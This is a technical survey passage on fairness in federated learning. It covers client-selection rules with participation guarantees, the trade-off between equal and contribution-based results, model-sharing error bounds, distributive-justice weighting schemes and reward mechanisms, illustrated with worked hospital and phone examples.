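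### Four rules for choosing clients

Under the simplest rule, the server picks $s$ of the $m$ clients with equal probability in each round, so every client has a chance of $s/m$. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes this as FedAvg's original rule.

Shi and colleagues argue that fair selection does not require equal probabilities, because clients differ in what they can offer. A less demanding rule guarantees each client a minimum rate of participation and lets the server fill the remaining places by any method.

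Another approach is to choose clients that are representative of the rest. For instance, a server might reserve places for clients with data from an under-represented demographic group. *Emulating Full Participation* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) requires clients with similar data to take part about equally often.

Finally, a federation can make training easier for weak devices, by giving them a smaller model or less work.

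The size of the federation limits which rules make sense. If a server runs 1,000 rounds with 1,000 phones in each, at most a million phones can train. In a population of ten million, at least nine in ten will never train, whatever rule the server uses. A fairness rule can then govern only each phone's chance of selection, or the share of places that goes to each kind of phone. A minimum participation rate for each client is also impractical when the phones are anonymous. Hospitals and banks seldom need one because they can often all take part in every round. Minimum rates are therefore most useful in federations with tens or hundreds of known devices.

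Such a guarantee also covers only the clients already in the federation. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) distinguishes choosing the initial pool of clients from choosing a subset for each round. A rule for choosing clients each round does not help a clinic that never enters the pool.

### A guaranteed minimum rate

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*, turned the minimum rate into a long-term constraint. Let $x_{k,t}$ be 1 if the server chooses client $k$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. For a guaranteed rate $\beta$, they require

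$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[x_{k,t}] \ge \beta \quad \text{for every client } k$$

The server cannot check a long-run average before training ends, so it keeps a running count of how far each client has fallen behind. Huang and colleagues call this count a virtual queue:

$$Z_{k,t+1} = \max(Z_{k,t}+\beta-x_{k,t},\;0)$$

The queue grows by $\beta$ in every round and shrinks by one whenever the server chooses the client. Adding up the changes over $T$ rounds, from a starting value of zero, gives

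$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_{k,t} \ge \beta-\frac{Z_{k,T+1}}{T}$$

If the queue stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero and the client gets its guaranteed rate.

Each round then runs as follows:

1. Clients report whether they are available.
2. The server estimates how long each would take, $\tau_k$, from its past rounds, its bandwidth and its free computing power. It uses optimistic estimates for clients it knows little about, so that it tries them.
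3. The server chooses the set $S$ of available clients that minimises

$$V\max_{k\in S}\tau_k-\sum_{k\in S}Z_{k,t}$$

4. The chosen clients train, and the server updates its time estimates and all the queues.

The first term in step 3 is the time taken by the slowest chosen client, since the server has to wait for that client. The second favours clients with long queues. A higher $V$ gives more weight to speed.

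Suppose a federation has $m=10$ clients, chooses $s=3$ per round and guarantees each a participation rate of $\beta=0.2$. The guarantees take $10\times0.2=2$ places per round on average, so they are feasible and leave one place free. A rate of 0.4 would need four places, and the queues would grow without limit. In general, $m\beta$ must not exceed $s$. Each client must also be available often enough to meet its guaranteed rate, since a client that is online in 15% of rounds cannot train in 20% of them.

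Suppose instead that nine clients take 2 seconds and the tenth takes 9, with all of them always available and $V=0.1$. Including the slow client adds 7 seconds to a round, which carries a penalty of $0.1\times7=0.7$. The server therefore chooses it only when its queue exceeds that of the client it would replace by more than 0.7. From the fourth round on, the fast clients take turns, and the third-longest queue among them is 0.4. The slow client's queue reaches 1.2 at the start of round 7, so the server chooses it for the first time then, and every five rounds after that, which is exactly the guaranteed rate. Rounds settle at an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with 4.1 under random selection and 2 if the server always chose fast clients.

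If $V$ is 0.5, the slow client still ends up with one round in five, but its first turn comes in round 21. If training stopped after 20 rounds, as it did for the German hospitals' heart scans, the client would never take part. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high $V$ weakens their guarantee in real training, although the guarantee holds for any $V$ over infinitely many rounds.

### Accuracy and training time

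Huang and colleagues tested the method, called RBCS-F, on 40 simulated clients of four speeds, with 8 places per round and a guaranteed rate of 0.15. Random selection had the best final accuracy on two image datasets, with RBCS-F close behind. A rival method that selected every client expected to finish within three seconds was ahead early but ended with lower accuracy. Shorter rounds did not always save time overall. In two of the CIFAR-10 tests, RBCS-F did better throughout training at $V=20$ than at $V=50$. Rounds were shorter at $V=50$, but the model needed more of them because data from slow clients arrived late.

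A newer comparison gives less reason to expect an accuracy gain. Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025), in *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, simulated 50 clients with 20 places per round. One of their fair methods, RBFF, divides a client's resources by one plus the number of times the server has already chosen it. A client with twice the resources therefore gets about twice as many turns. They measured evenness with Jain's index:

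$$J=\frac{\bigl(\sum_k n_k\bigr)^2}{m\sum_k n_k^2}$$

where $n_k$ here is the number of times the server chose client $k$. The index is 1 if all clients had equal turns and 0.4 if the same 20 of the 50 clients trained every time. The table gives results for handwritten characters when each client had only two kinds of character.

| Clients' speeds | Selection | Accuracy | Time (thousand seconds) | Jain's index |
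|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | 31.6% | 25.5 | 0.97 |
| Fixed | RBFF | 35.0% | 24.0 | 0.87 |
| Fixed | Fastest processors | 29.7% | 17.5 | 0.40 |
| Changing | Random | 38.2% | 26.3 | 0.97 |
| Changing | RBFF | 38.6% | 22.9 | 0.99 |
| Changing | Fastest processors | 36.3% | 19.2 | 0.97 |

With fixed speeds, choosing the clients with the fastest processors took about a third less time than random selection, but accuracy was two percentage points lower. Choosing faster clients doesn't always reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, when each client had only two classes of image, choosing the clients with the fastest connections gave 24.4% accuracy, compared with 18.9% for random selection.

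Choosing the fastest clients looks almost perfectly fair in Zaland and colleagues' test with changing speeds because they redrew every client's speed from the same range in each round, so every client was sometimes among the fastest. An old phone is slow in most rounds, so its chance of being chosen is closer to that of a slow client in the fixed-speed test.

### Clients that fail to finish

A phone may accept a task and then lose its connection or run out of power. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Client Selection for Federated Learning with Volatile Clients*, proposed a method for this problem called E3CS. It gives client $k$ the selection probability

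$$p_k=\beta+(s-m\beta)\frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Every client starts with the guaranteed selection probability $\beta$, and the server divides the remaining places according to the scores $u_k$. A client's score rises when it returns an update, and rises more if its chance of selection was small, to compensate for having had fewer opportunities to return one. The server caps selection probabilities at one.

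As before, $\beta$ can be at most $s/m$, and at that value every client has the same chance. The tests used 100 clients with 20 places per round, so the limit was 0.2. The clients were in four equal groups that completed 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of their tasks. With $\beta=0.1$, half the places go towards the guaranteed minimum. If the scores favoured only the 25 most reliable clients, each of them would have a 0.5 probability of selection and every other client 0.1. The server would then receive about 14 updates per round, compared with 9.5 under random selection.

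The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when most of each client's images were of one class.

| Selection | Rounds to 45% accuracy | Rounds to 55% accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable clients only | 246 | 817 | 57.8% |
| E3CS, no guarantee | 307 | 636 | 61.0% |
| E3CS, $\beta=0.1$ | 362 | 767 | 65.6% |
| E3CS, equal chances after the first quarter of training | 307 | 631 | 65.5% |
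| Random | 472 | 930 | 65.2% |
| Clients with the highest loss | 689 | 1,517 | 60.5% |

Guaranteeing half the places did not reduce final accuracy compared with random selection, and the model reached 55% accuracy in 18% fewer rounds. The version that ignored fairness for the first quarter of training was even faster. Reliable clients supply enough data for early progress, but later the model needs examples from the other clients too.

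In this test, choosing the clients with the highest loss to make performance more even backfired. Clients that often failed seldom influenced the model, so they had high losses, and the server kept choosing them even though they kept failing. When all clients had similar data, the same rule had the highest final accuracy in the comparison, at 72.5%.

Clients that are selected equally often still participate unequally when some fail more often than others. Under random selection, the server chose each client in 20% of rounds. A client that completed 90% of its tasks therefore contributed in 18% of rounds, while one that completed 10% contributed in 2%.

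### Phones that are rarely available

*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) uses records of when real phones were both charging and on wi-fi. Of 1,000 phones, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% were available less than half the time. Selecting at random from the available phones would give many phones very few chances to take part in training.

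To remedy this, Behfar and Mortier weight each available phone by one divided by its long-run availability. In the example of 200 expensive and 800 cheap phones, each expensive phone gets a weight of 1.25 and each cheap one a weight of 5. The 160 available expensive phones then have a total weight of 200, and the 160 available cheap ones 800. Expensive phones therefore get 20% of the places, their share of the population.

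The proof that this equalises selection in the long run depends on an unstated assumption that every client is available often enough. A server that chooses 10 of 100 phones per round can give them equal turns only if each is available in at least 10% of rounds, and more than a fifth of the phones in the records were available less often than that. The server also has to recognise each phone to estimate its availability.

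Behfar and Mortier's principle, cumulative utility parity, is that clients should benefit equally per opportunity to take part, which is not quite the same as having equal turns. They divide each client's total benefit by its availability and compare the results. Suppose the server chooses 32 phones per round for 1,000 rounds, and each turn brings the same benefit. Random selection gives an expensive phone about 80 turns and a cheap one about 20. Dividing by their availabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 100 for both, so random selection already satisfies the principle. The weighted rule gives both phones 32 turns, but the results are then 40 and 160, so it does not satisfy the principle. A federation has to decide whether a phone that is rarely online should get as many turns as the others, or only its share of the rounds in which it was available.

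### Smaller models and partial work

Weighting cannot help a phone with too little memory to train the model. Németh and colleagues describe several methods that reduce the demands on weak devices. Federated Dropout gives clients networks with fewer neurons, which the server combines into a larger one. It cut the data sent to clients 14-fold, the data sent back 28-fold and local computation 1.7-fold. HeteroFL gives each weak client a cropped part of the full network's parameters. In one test, half the clients trained the smallest version and half trained the largest, which had 250 times as many parameters. Accuracy was similar to when every client trained the largest version.

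Clients can also do fewer passes over their data. Plain averaging then pulls the model towards clients that did more work. To counter this, some methods penalise local models for moving far from the shared one, or give more weight to clients that did less work. Another method lets clients with bad connections ignore lost packets instead of requesting them again.

These methods let more clients take part, but not equally. With HeteroFL, weak clients train only the parameters in their cropped version of the model, and only stronger clients train the rest. If the weak clients are cheap phones, the remaining parameters will reflect the habits of people who own expensive phones.

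### Does a fair chance lead to a fair model?

The paper on volatile clients distinguishes selection fairness from good-intent fairness, the goal of agnostic federated learning, which is to make losses more uniform across clients. Huang and colleagues want selection fairness because biased selection makes it harder to reduce the average loss, and they do not consider whether individual losses are uniform. They therefore report the shared model's accuracy but not how it varies across clients.

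The earlier example of three hospitals shows that full participation doesn't ensure equal performance. Weighting by dataset size still favours the model that fails hospital C, even when all three hospitals train in every round. Random selection with the same weights only approximates full participation, so it doesn't tend to correct this. Uniform selection also leaves performance unequal when clients need different answers to the same input, or when some clients' data are harder to predict.

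Conversely, a client may get a good model without ever taking part, if others with similar data do. LongFed, the method in *Emulating Full Participation*, makes use of this. In each round, it looks for a small set of clients whose updates closely match those of the whole federation. It also limits differences in how often similar clients take part:

$$\text{if } \lVert \nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_j(w)\rVert^2 \le \epsilon, \quad \text{then } |p_i-p_j|\le\delta$$

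Here $p_i$ is the share of rounds in which the server chose client $i$. Each principle covers a weakness in the other. Suppose the clients form two clusters with different data. With the limit alone, the server could choose only clients from one cluster. If it only had to match the whole federation, it would choose from both clusters but could pick the same client from each one in every round.

Li and colleagues tested LongFed with 100 clients and found that its accuracy was comparable to training with all of them. They also required three other methods to select clients uniformly, with 5 clients per round and at most two classes of image per client. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of all three. On a set of clothing images, accuracy fell for one method, stayed about the same for another and rose slightly for the third, which had been choosing the same clients repeatedly. In one test,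 two methods began choosing the same five clients after 55 rounds and kept them for most of the remaining 200 or so.

LongFed measures fairness by how much participation rates vary among similar clients, so a good score does not show that the model works equally well for them. The limit also does not protect a client whose data resemble no other client's. Such a client depends entirely on the server's attempt to match the whole federation, and with five places per round, the server may accept a poor match for that client.

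Behfar and Mortier measured accuracy for each client. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients for 50 rounds, using the phone availability records. Their method chose clients more evenly than q-FFL and had a much higher average accuracy, at 80.4% compared with 60.1%. Jain's index for clients' accuracies was 0.975, compared with 0.72 for q-FFL. They call their result near-perfect, but given the average accuracy, it implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 37 for q-FFL. More even participation may have helped, but the results table has no row for plain random selection, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the selection rule.

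### Choosing clients by merit

Servers often have good reasons to prefer some clients, but when they select by contribution, a client they stop choosing has no chance to improve its record. Clients with unusual data are most at risk, because their contribution scores can be too low.

*Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023) deals with this by combining clients' reputations with queues like those in RBCS-F, so that a client with a poor reputation gains priority as it waits. *FairEnergy* (2025) balances the quality of updates against the energy needed to send them, and requires a minimum rate of recent participation. It tracks that rate with a moving average:

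$$q_{k,t}=\rho\,q_{k,t-1}+(1-\rho)\,x_{k,t}$$

With $\rho=0.9$, a client's average falls from 0.2 to below 0.1 after seven rounds without a turn. A long-run average reacts more slowly, so a server could choose a client often at the start and then ignore it for a long time.

Selecting for low carbon emissions can also exclude clients. In *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (2026), a rule based only on emissions led to very uneven participation. A second version set a minimum and maximum number of rounds per client and barred clients from training in consecutive rounds. Every client then took part at least once in 100 rounds, and none took part in 20 or more. But a client that trained only once, early on, would probably have little effect on the final model, because later rounds without its data could undo most of its update.

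## Equal results or results in proportion to contribution

After a federation has chosen which clients train, its members must still decide how good a model each receives. Supporters of performance fairness want similar results for all clients, while supporters of collaborative fairness want clients that contribute more to receive better models.

### Four hospitals

Suppose four hospitals could reach accuracies of 85%, 78%, 72% and 60% by each training alone, and a federation could give them either of two sets of results.

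| | Alone | Equal results | Graded results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| Hospital 2 | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Hospital 3 | 72% | 80% | 78% |
| Hospital 4 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Average | 73.75% | 80% | 80% |
| Variance | 84 | 0 | 66 |
| Correlation with accuracy alone | – | undefined | 0.999 |

Both sets of results have the same average accuracy, so the choice depends only on how the accuracy is spread. Performance fairness favours the equal results because they have no variance, while collaborative fairness favours the graded ones, despite a variance of 66 (0.0066 with accuracies written as fractions). Lyu and colleagues' correlation is undefined for the equal results, since it requires some variance. The equal results also give Hospital 1 a lower accuracy than it achieved by training alone.

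A method can have a high correlation and a low variance without reconciling the two aims, because the measures are easier to satisfy together than the aims are. Suppose the server gave each hospital a model with an accuracy of 80%, plus a hundredth of the difference between the hospital's standalone accuracy and the average standalone accuracy. The four accuracies would be 80.11%, 80.04%, 79.98% and 79.86%, with a variance of 0.008 and a correlation of 1 with standalone accuracy. Both scores are almost perfect, yet hospital 1 still loses nearly five points by joining, and its lead over hospital 4 shrinks from 25 points to a quarter of a point.

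The table also treats accuracy as a fixed total to be divided, although models can be copied. If the four hospitals have similar patients, the server could give them all hospital 1's 90% model, so their accuracy would differ only if the server withheld that model from some of them. If their patients differ, improving the model for one hospital can make it worse for another.

Experiments have so far revealed little about the size of the conflict. Xu and Lyu calculated the contribution correlation for q-FFL, which gives extra weight to clients with high losses. The correlation ranged from −0.76 to 0.94 across 11 settings, while that of their own method, RFFL, ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 and was higher in every setting. But this comparison is weak evidence of the conflict's size because q-FFL performed poorly in these tests. Its average accuracy was below that of clients training alone in all 11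 settings, and in one of them it was 27% against 88%.

### Where ordinary averaging falls

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, approach the question mathematically. They define two kinds of fairness in terms of clients' errors. A federation satisfies egalitarian fairness at level $\lambda$ if, for every pair of clients,

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_i}{\mathrm{err}_j} \le \lambda$$

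so $\lambda=1$ means equal errors. It satisfies proportional fairness at level $\alpha$ if, whenever client $i$ has no more data than client $j$,

$$\mathrm{err}_i \le \alpha\,\frac{n_j}{n_i}\,\mathrm{err}_j$$

Under exact proportionality, a client with three times the data has a third of the error. Donahue and Kleinberg say that a federation cannot achieve equal and proportional fairness at once, which is true of exact equality and exact proportionality when clients differ in size. But the formal definition of proportional fairness only limits how large the smaller client's error can be, so equal errors easily satisfy it.

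To calculate the errors, they use a simple task in which each client estimates an average, such as the daily number of coronavirus cases in its town. Single observations vary around the town's true average with variance $\mu$ (the noise), and the true averages vary between towns with variance $\sigma^2$ (the bias). If the server combines the clients' estimates by dataset size, as FedAvg does, client $j$'s expected squared error is

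$$\mathrm{err}_j = \frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\ne j} n_i^2 + \bigl(\sum_{i \ne j} n_i\bigr)^2}{N^2}$$

where $N$ is the total number of samples. The first term is the same for everyone and falls as the federation grows. The second is the cost of using other towns' data, and it is larger for clients that supply a smaller share of the total.

Two clients have 10 and 30 samples, with noise of 10 and bias of 0.1. If each trains alone, their errors are $10/10 = 1$ and $10/30 = 0.333$. If they train together, the noise term is $10/40 = 0.25$ for both. Bias adds $0.1 \times (30^2+30^2)/40^2 = 0.1125$ to the small client's error and $0.1 \times (10^2+10^2)/40^2 = 0.0125$ to the large client's.

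| | Error with 10 samples | Error with 30 samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.000 | 0.333 | 3.00 |
| FedAvg | 0.3625 | 0.2625 | 1.38 |
| Best separate average for each client | 0.348 | 0.261 | 1.33 |

Both clients gain from joining, but the small one cuts its error by 64% and the large one by 21%. In this model, a client training alone has an error of $\mu/n$, so results are always in exact proportion to contribution. To stay in proportion after joining, all clients would have to cut their errors by the same percentage. Under FedAvg, with no fairness method, the small client's error is 1.38 times the large one's, much closer to equality (1) than to proportion (3).

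Donahue and Kleinberg also prove a limit on how unequal the errors can get. The worst case is a federation of two in which the small client contributes almost nothing. The large client's error is then about $\mu/n_\ell$, where $n_\ell$ is its number of samples. The small client uses practically the same estimate but also bears the difference between the two towns, which adds $2\sigma^2$. The ratio therefore cannot exceed

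$$1 + \frac{2\sigma^2 n_\ell}{\mu}$$

In the example this is 1.6. If the large client had 300 samples, the limit would be 7. More data at the large client removes the noise in the shared estimate but not the bias, which mainly affects the small client.

Their result on voluntary federations is more surprising. If no member of a FedAvg federation would do better alone, then $\alpha \le 1$, meaning a smaller client's error is never higher than proportionality would allow. In their example, a client with 6 samples, noise of 10 and bias of 1 has an error of 1.67 when it trains alone.

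| Larger client's samples | Small client's error | Larger client's error (alone) | Ratio of errors | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.491 (0.500) | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.333 (0.333) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.251 (0.250) | 6.89 | 6.67 |

With 20 samples at the larger client, both clients gain and the ratio of errors is below the ratio of sizes, while with 40 both lose and the ratio of errors is above it. These outcomes switch at the same point because, in a federation of two, both clients gain and the ratio of errors stays below the ratio of sizes exactly when $\mu(n_s+n_\ell) > 2\sigma^2 n_s n_\ell$, where $n_s$ is the small client's number of samples. If each client instead gets the average that suits it best, as in the last row of the earlier table, $\alpha$ never exceeds 1, whether or not the clients are free to leave.

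Both egalitarians and supporters of proportional fairness can use these results. The smaller client always has the higher error, which an egalitarian may want to correct. In a federation that everyone wants to stay in, though, the smaller client never does worse than its contribution warrants under proportional fairness, and a large contributor may feel that the smaller client usually does too well. The formulas cover estimating averages and, with enough samples, linear regression. They measure contribution only by the number of samples, so a hospital with a few excellent scans counts as a small contributor.

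### Effort or circumstance

Whether the small client in these examples deserves a higher error depends on why it is small. Donahue and Kleinberg describe two hospitals, one with less data. If that hospital has less data because it is poor, they think a federation might reasonably aim for equal errors. If both hospitals have similar resources and one has put less work into collecting data, equal errors would fail to reward the other's effort.

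Carey and Wu extend this example to a network of three hospitals that want to classify brain tumours. They match each situation with a theory of distributive justice, the branch of philosophy about how a society should share benefits and burdens.

| Situation | Aim of the federation | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital is rural and sees too few patients to train a good model; the others could manage alone | Raise the rural hospital's performance | Rawls's difference principle |
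| One hospital cannot afford good scanners | Similar performance at all three | Egalitarianism |
| All have the same funding, but one chose to spend less on good scans | Better performance for the two that made the effort | Desert |
| All have the same funding and work equally hard, but each region has different kinds of tumour | The highest overall accuracy | Utilitarianism |

Knowing why a client gets poor results does not always determine which fairness principle applies. The rural hospital and the hospital with poor scanners are both disadvantaged by circumstances beyond their control, yet Carey and Wu apply different theories to them. The choice of theory matters when equal results would leave everyone worse off than unequal ones. A strict egalitarian would still keep results equal, whereas Rawls's principle permits inequalities that benefit the worst-off.

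Federations will often not know the cause either. A hospital may have few records because it is poor, because its managers neglected the problem, or both, and the server receives only the model updates. Carey and Wu leave out luck egalitarianism, which would compensate people for bad luck but not for their own choices, because they see no direct way to separate the two in federated learning. The payment rule described earlier, which pays clients by the share of their own data that they use, is a rough attempt to separate them. A public hospital network could also inspect its members' budgets, but competing banks would have an incentive to blame every data shortage on bad luck.

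### UDJ-FL

Carey and Wu's framework, UDJ-FL, lets an engineer choose among the four theories by changing a few settings. It describes each client by its aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in its data that further training cannot remove. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is an example. Before the federation starts, each client trains a model alone and calculates the average entropy of its predictions:

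$$v_k = -\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\sum_c P(c \mid x_i)\,\log P(c \mid x_i)$$

Here $P(c \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. An example on which the model is split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and one on which it is 99% sure has 0.06. The federation then minimises

$$\sum_{k} v_k^{\gamma}\,F_k(w)^{r\beta}$$

The settings $r$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine which clients count for more.

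| Theory | Term for each client | Clients with more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $F_k/v_k$ | Those with clear data |
| Egalitarian | $v_k F_k$ | Those with ambiguous data |
| Rawlsian | $v_k F_k^{1+\beta}$, with a large $\beta$ | Those with ambiguous data and high losses |
| Desert | $F_k^{-\beta_k}$, with $\beta_k$ larger for clearer data | Those with clear data and low losses |

Training with the desert formula still lowers the losses, even though making $F_k^{-\beta_k}$ small would by itself make the loss large. The training rule divides the combined update by a second quantity that is normally also negative, so the signs cancel.

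Using one number for every theory brings back the problem of effort and circumstance. A client with a high $v_k$ is treated as the least advantaged under the Rawlsian setting and as the smallest contributor under the desert setting, depending only on which setting the engineer chooses. The number can also fail to reflect a disadvantage at all. The rural hospital in Carey and Wu's example has too few scans, but if those scans are clear, UDJ-FL would not identify it as disadvantaged.

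Carey and Wu tested UDJ-FL with five clients whose data ranged from almost all clear to almost all ambiguous. In the results below for handwritten digits, overall accuracy covers clear images only, and the next two columns give accuracy on the client's own test data.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Client with most ambiguous data | Client with clearest data | Standard deviation across clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
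| FedAvg | 93.8% | 87.3% | 96.0% | 4.0 |
| UDJ-FL, utilitarian | 94.3% | 82.1% | 96.2% | 6.8 |
| UDJ-FL, egalitarian | 92.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% | 2.2 |
| UDJ-FL, Rawlsian | 90.4% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 3.6 |
| UDJ-FL, desert | 88.2% | 64.7% | 95.6% | 13.3 |
| Agnostic method | 91.0% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 2.4 |

The settings change who benefits, but the Rawlsian one doesn't follow Rawls's principle. It gave the client with the most ambiguous data slightly lower accuracy than FedAvg did, and 3.5 points lower than the egalitarian setting did. Carey and Wu count it as a success because their measure compares that client's change in accuracy with the average change for the others, a loss of 6.8 points. On a second dataset, of traffic signs, the same client's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, while the others lost 14.4 points on average. Rawls's principle gives no reason to accept this kind of levelling down.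 On the digits, the agnostic method came closer to the Rawlsian aim, with the highest accuracy of any method for that client.

The desert setting improved desert only slightly and greatly reduced accuracy for the client with the most ambiguous data. Carey and Wu measure desert by the correlation between clients' ambiguity and their accuracy, where −1 is ideal. On the digits, the correlation moved only from −0.90 under FedAvg to −0.93, while that client's accuracy dropped to 64.7%. It had reached 91.0% on its own data by training alone. On the traffic signs it got 46.3%, compared with 89.4% alone, so it would have good reason to leave.

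The egalitarian setting worked best, nearly halving the standard deviation on the digits. But q-FFL with $q=0$, which gives no extra weight to high losses, did just as well on the digits and better on the traffic signs (0.6 against 0.9), so the weighting by uncertainty may not be the cause of the improvement.

Carey and Wu acknowledge that UDJ-FL can follow only one theory at a time. A hospital network might want to help a member with poor scanners but not one that neglected its scans. Any setting that gives more weight to ambiguous data would help both.

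### Equal models with unequal payment

A federation can also give everyone the same model and reward contributions with money. Suppose the four hospitals get equal results, and each receives £10,000 for every point by which the accuracy it reaches by training alone is above the average, or pays £10,000 for every point below. Hospital 1 receives £112,500 and hospital 2 receives £42,500, while hospital 3 pays £17,500 and hospital 4 pays £137,500. The hospitals' accuracies with the shared model have no variance, and the payments have a correlation of 1 with the accuracies they reach alone.

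Money from an outside body removes the conflict, at least for clients that would accept it in place of a lead over their rivals. If the clients pay each other instead, the conflict is over their budgets rather than their models. Hospital 4 then pays the most, which is hard to defend if its data are poor because the hospital lacks money.

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, exclude payments from their reward scheme for similar reasons. Some clients with valuable data may have no money, and clients would argue about how much each should pay. A government may not be allowed to pay firms with tax money, and hospitals mainly want a better model. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (2019) mentions surveys in which people felt that data and money were not exchangeable.

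When clients' data vary in usefulness, a federation that uses payments may have to choose between matching rewards to contributions and maximising the clients' total benefit. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) compares rewards based on the Shapley value with prices designed to maximise total benefit. It scores each scheme by reciprocity, where 1 means that rewards match contributions. With three clients whose data were equally useful to one another, both schemes scored 1. When usefulness varied, the Shapley rewards still scored 1, but the prices scored 0.80 in one case and 0.68 in another.

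### A guaranteed floor with graded rewards above it

Sim and colleagues' scheme gives clients models of different value, but the federation can guarantee that no client gets a worse model than it could train on its own data. They measure a model's value by how much the data reduce uncertainty about its parameters, so clients don't have to agree on a test set.

Rewards strictly proportional to the Shapley value can break this guarantee. In Sim and colleagues' example, one party's data are worth 7 alone, another's are worth 5, and together they are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. If the larger contributor gets the full model, worth 8, the other should get three-fifths of that, or 4.8, which is less than the 5 it started with. Sim and colleagues therefore soften the proportion:

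$$\text{reward}_k = \left(\frac{\phi_k}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho} \times \text{value of the full model}$$

Here $\phi_k$ is client $k$'s Shapley value and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest. At $\rho=1$ the smaller contributor gets 4.8. At about 0.92 it gets 5, at 0.5 it gets 6.2, and at 0 it gets 8. The larger contributor gets 8 at every $\rho$, so lowering $\rho$ reduces only its lead. Setting $\rho$ to 0 gives the greatest total value but breaks Sim and colleagues' fairness conditions, which require a larger contributor to get a better model. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* measures contributions by ratios instead of differences and has the same trade-offs.

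A floor can also be higher than what clients achieve alone. If the four hospitals have similar patients and the server has a 90% model, it could guarantee everyone 80% and allocate accuracy above that according to contribution, giving 90%, 87.2%, 84.8% and 80%. The correlation is 1 and the variance is 13. Every hospital does at least as well as under either set of results in the first table, and hospitals 2 and 3 do better than under both. This makes the conflict much smaller, but it remains above the floor, since hospital 4 gets 80% even though the server could just as easily give it a copy of the 90% model.

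Sim and colleagues' method would need some adaptation for federated learning. A trusted central party collects everyone's data and adds noise to the other parties' data before training each party's model, whereas federated clients keep their data. The measure of value is also imperfect. In two experiments, about 15% of the models predicted worse than the party's own model, even though they were supposed to be more valuable.

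### The same model, sooner

Lin and colleagues reward larger contributors with earlier access to the latest model. In each round, their server chooses some clients to receive it, and a client with an estimated contribution of $\psi_k$ has a probability proportional to $e^{\psi_k/\beta}$ in each draw. A small $\beta$ strongly favours large contributors, and a very large one makes the chances nearly equal. All clients should eventually reach the same model, as long as none goes too long without an update.

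They tested this on handwritten digits with 30 clients, whose images had different amounts of noise. The table shows the correlation between a client's noise and its average loss during training, so a higher correlation means rewards follow data quality more closely.

| $\beta$ | Correlation | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/350 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 1/100 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
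| 1/20 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 1/10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

At $\beta = 1/100$, the method has the highest correlation and a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, so it seems to offer both kinds of fairness. The small spread also means that the best contributors gained almost nothing over the worst, which seems unlikely to persuade a bank to share its data. A stronger incentive requires a longer delay for the other clients. The conflict therefore shifts from the quality of the model to when clients receive it, which matters little to some clients but a great deal to a trading firm. The method also rewards clients by choosing them for training, which conflicts with equal chances of participation.

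### Equal gains over local training

Another compromise gives every client the same improvement over what it could do alone. With an average of 80%, each of the four hospitals would gain 6.25 points and end up with 91.25%, 84.25%, 78.25% and 66.25%. Adding the same amount to each accuracy doesn't change the differences between them, so the correlation is exactly 1 and the variance is still 84. By these measures, equal gains fully achieve collaborative fairness without making the results any more equal. Hospital 4 stays as far behind the others as it started, even if it started behind because it was poor.

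Equal gains can also be zero. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) correctly concludes that all participants benefit equally under a mechanism it describes, but each participant's benefit, after its costs, only equals the most it could have obtained by training alone.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Erraji and colleagues' loss gap parity uses the best possible model for each client's data. Suppose hospital 4 reaches only 60% alone because it has few records, although its patients are no harder to diagnose than the others'. Equal gaps to the best possible model would then mean equal results, and hospital 4 would get 80%. It would get 66.25% if the baseline were the model each hospital trained alone.

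## Whether fairness between clients protects the people they serve

Only group fairness compares people. Performance, collaborative and participation fairness compare clients, such as hospitals, by how accuracy is divided among them, whether as equal results, graded results or equal gains.

### Equal hospitals with unequal patients

Suppose every hospital in a federation has 100 ill patients, and the shared model detects 80 of them.

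| | Ill patients | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Group Y | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Whole hospital | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The detection rate is the same at every hospital. If the hospitals also contribute equally and train in every round, the federation satisfies the three definitions that compare clients: performance, collaborative and participation fairness. Yet the model misses 40% of ill patients in group Y and 15% in group X, an equal opportunity gap of 25 percentage points at every hospital.

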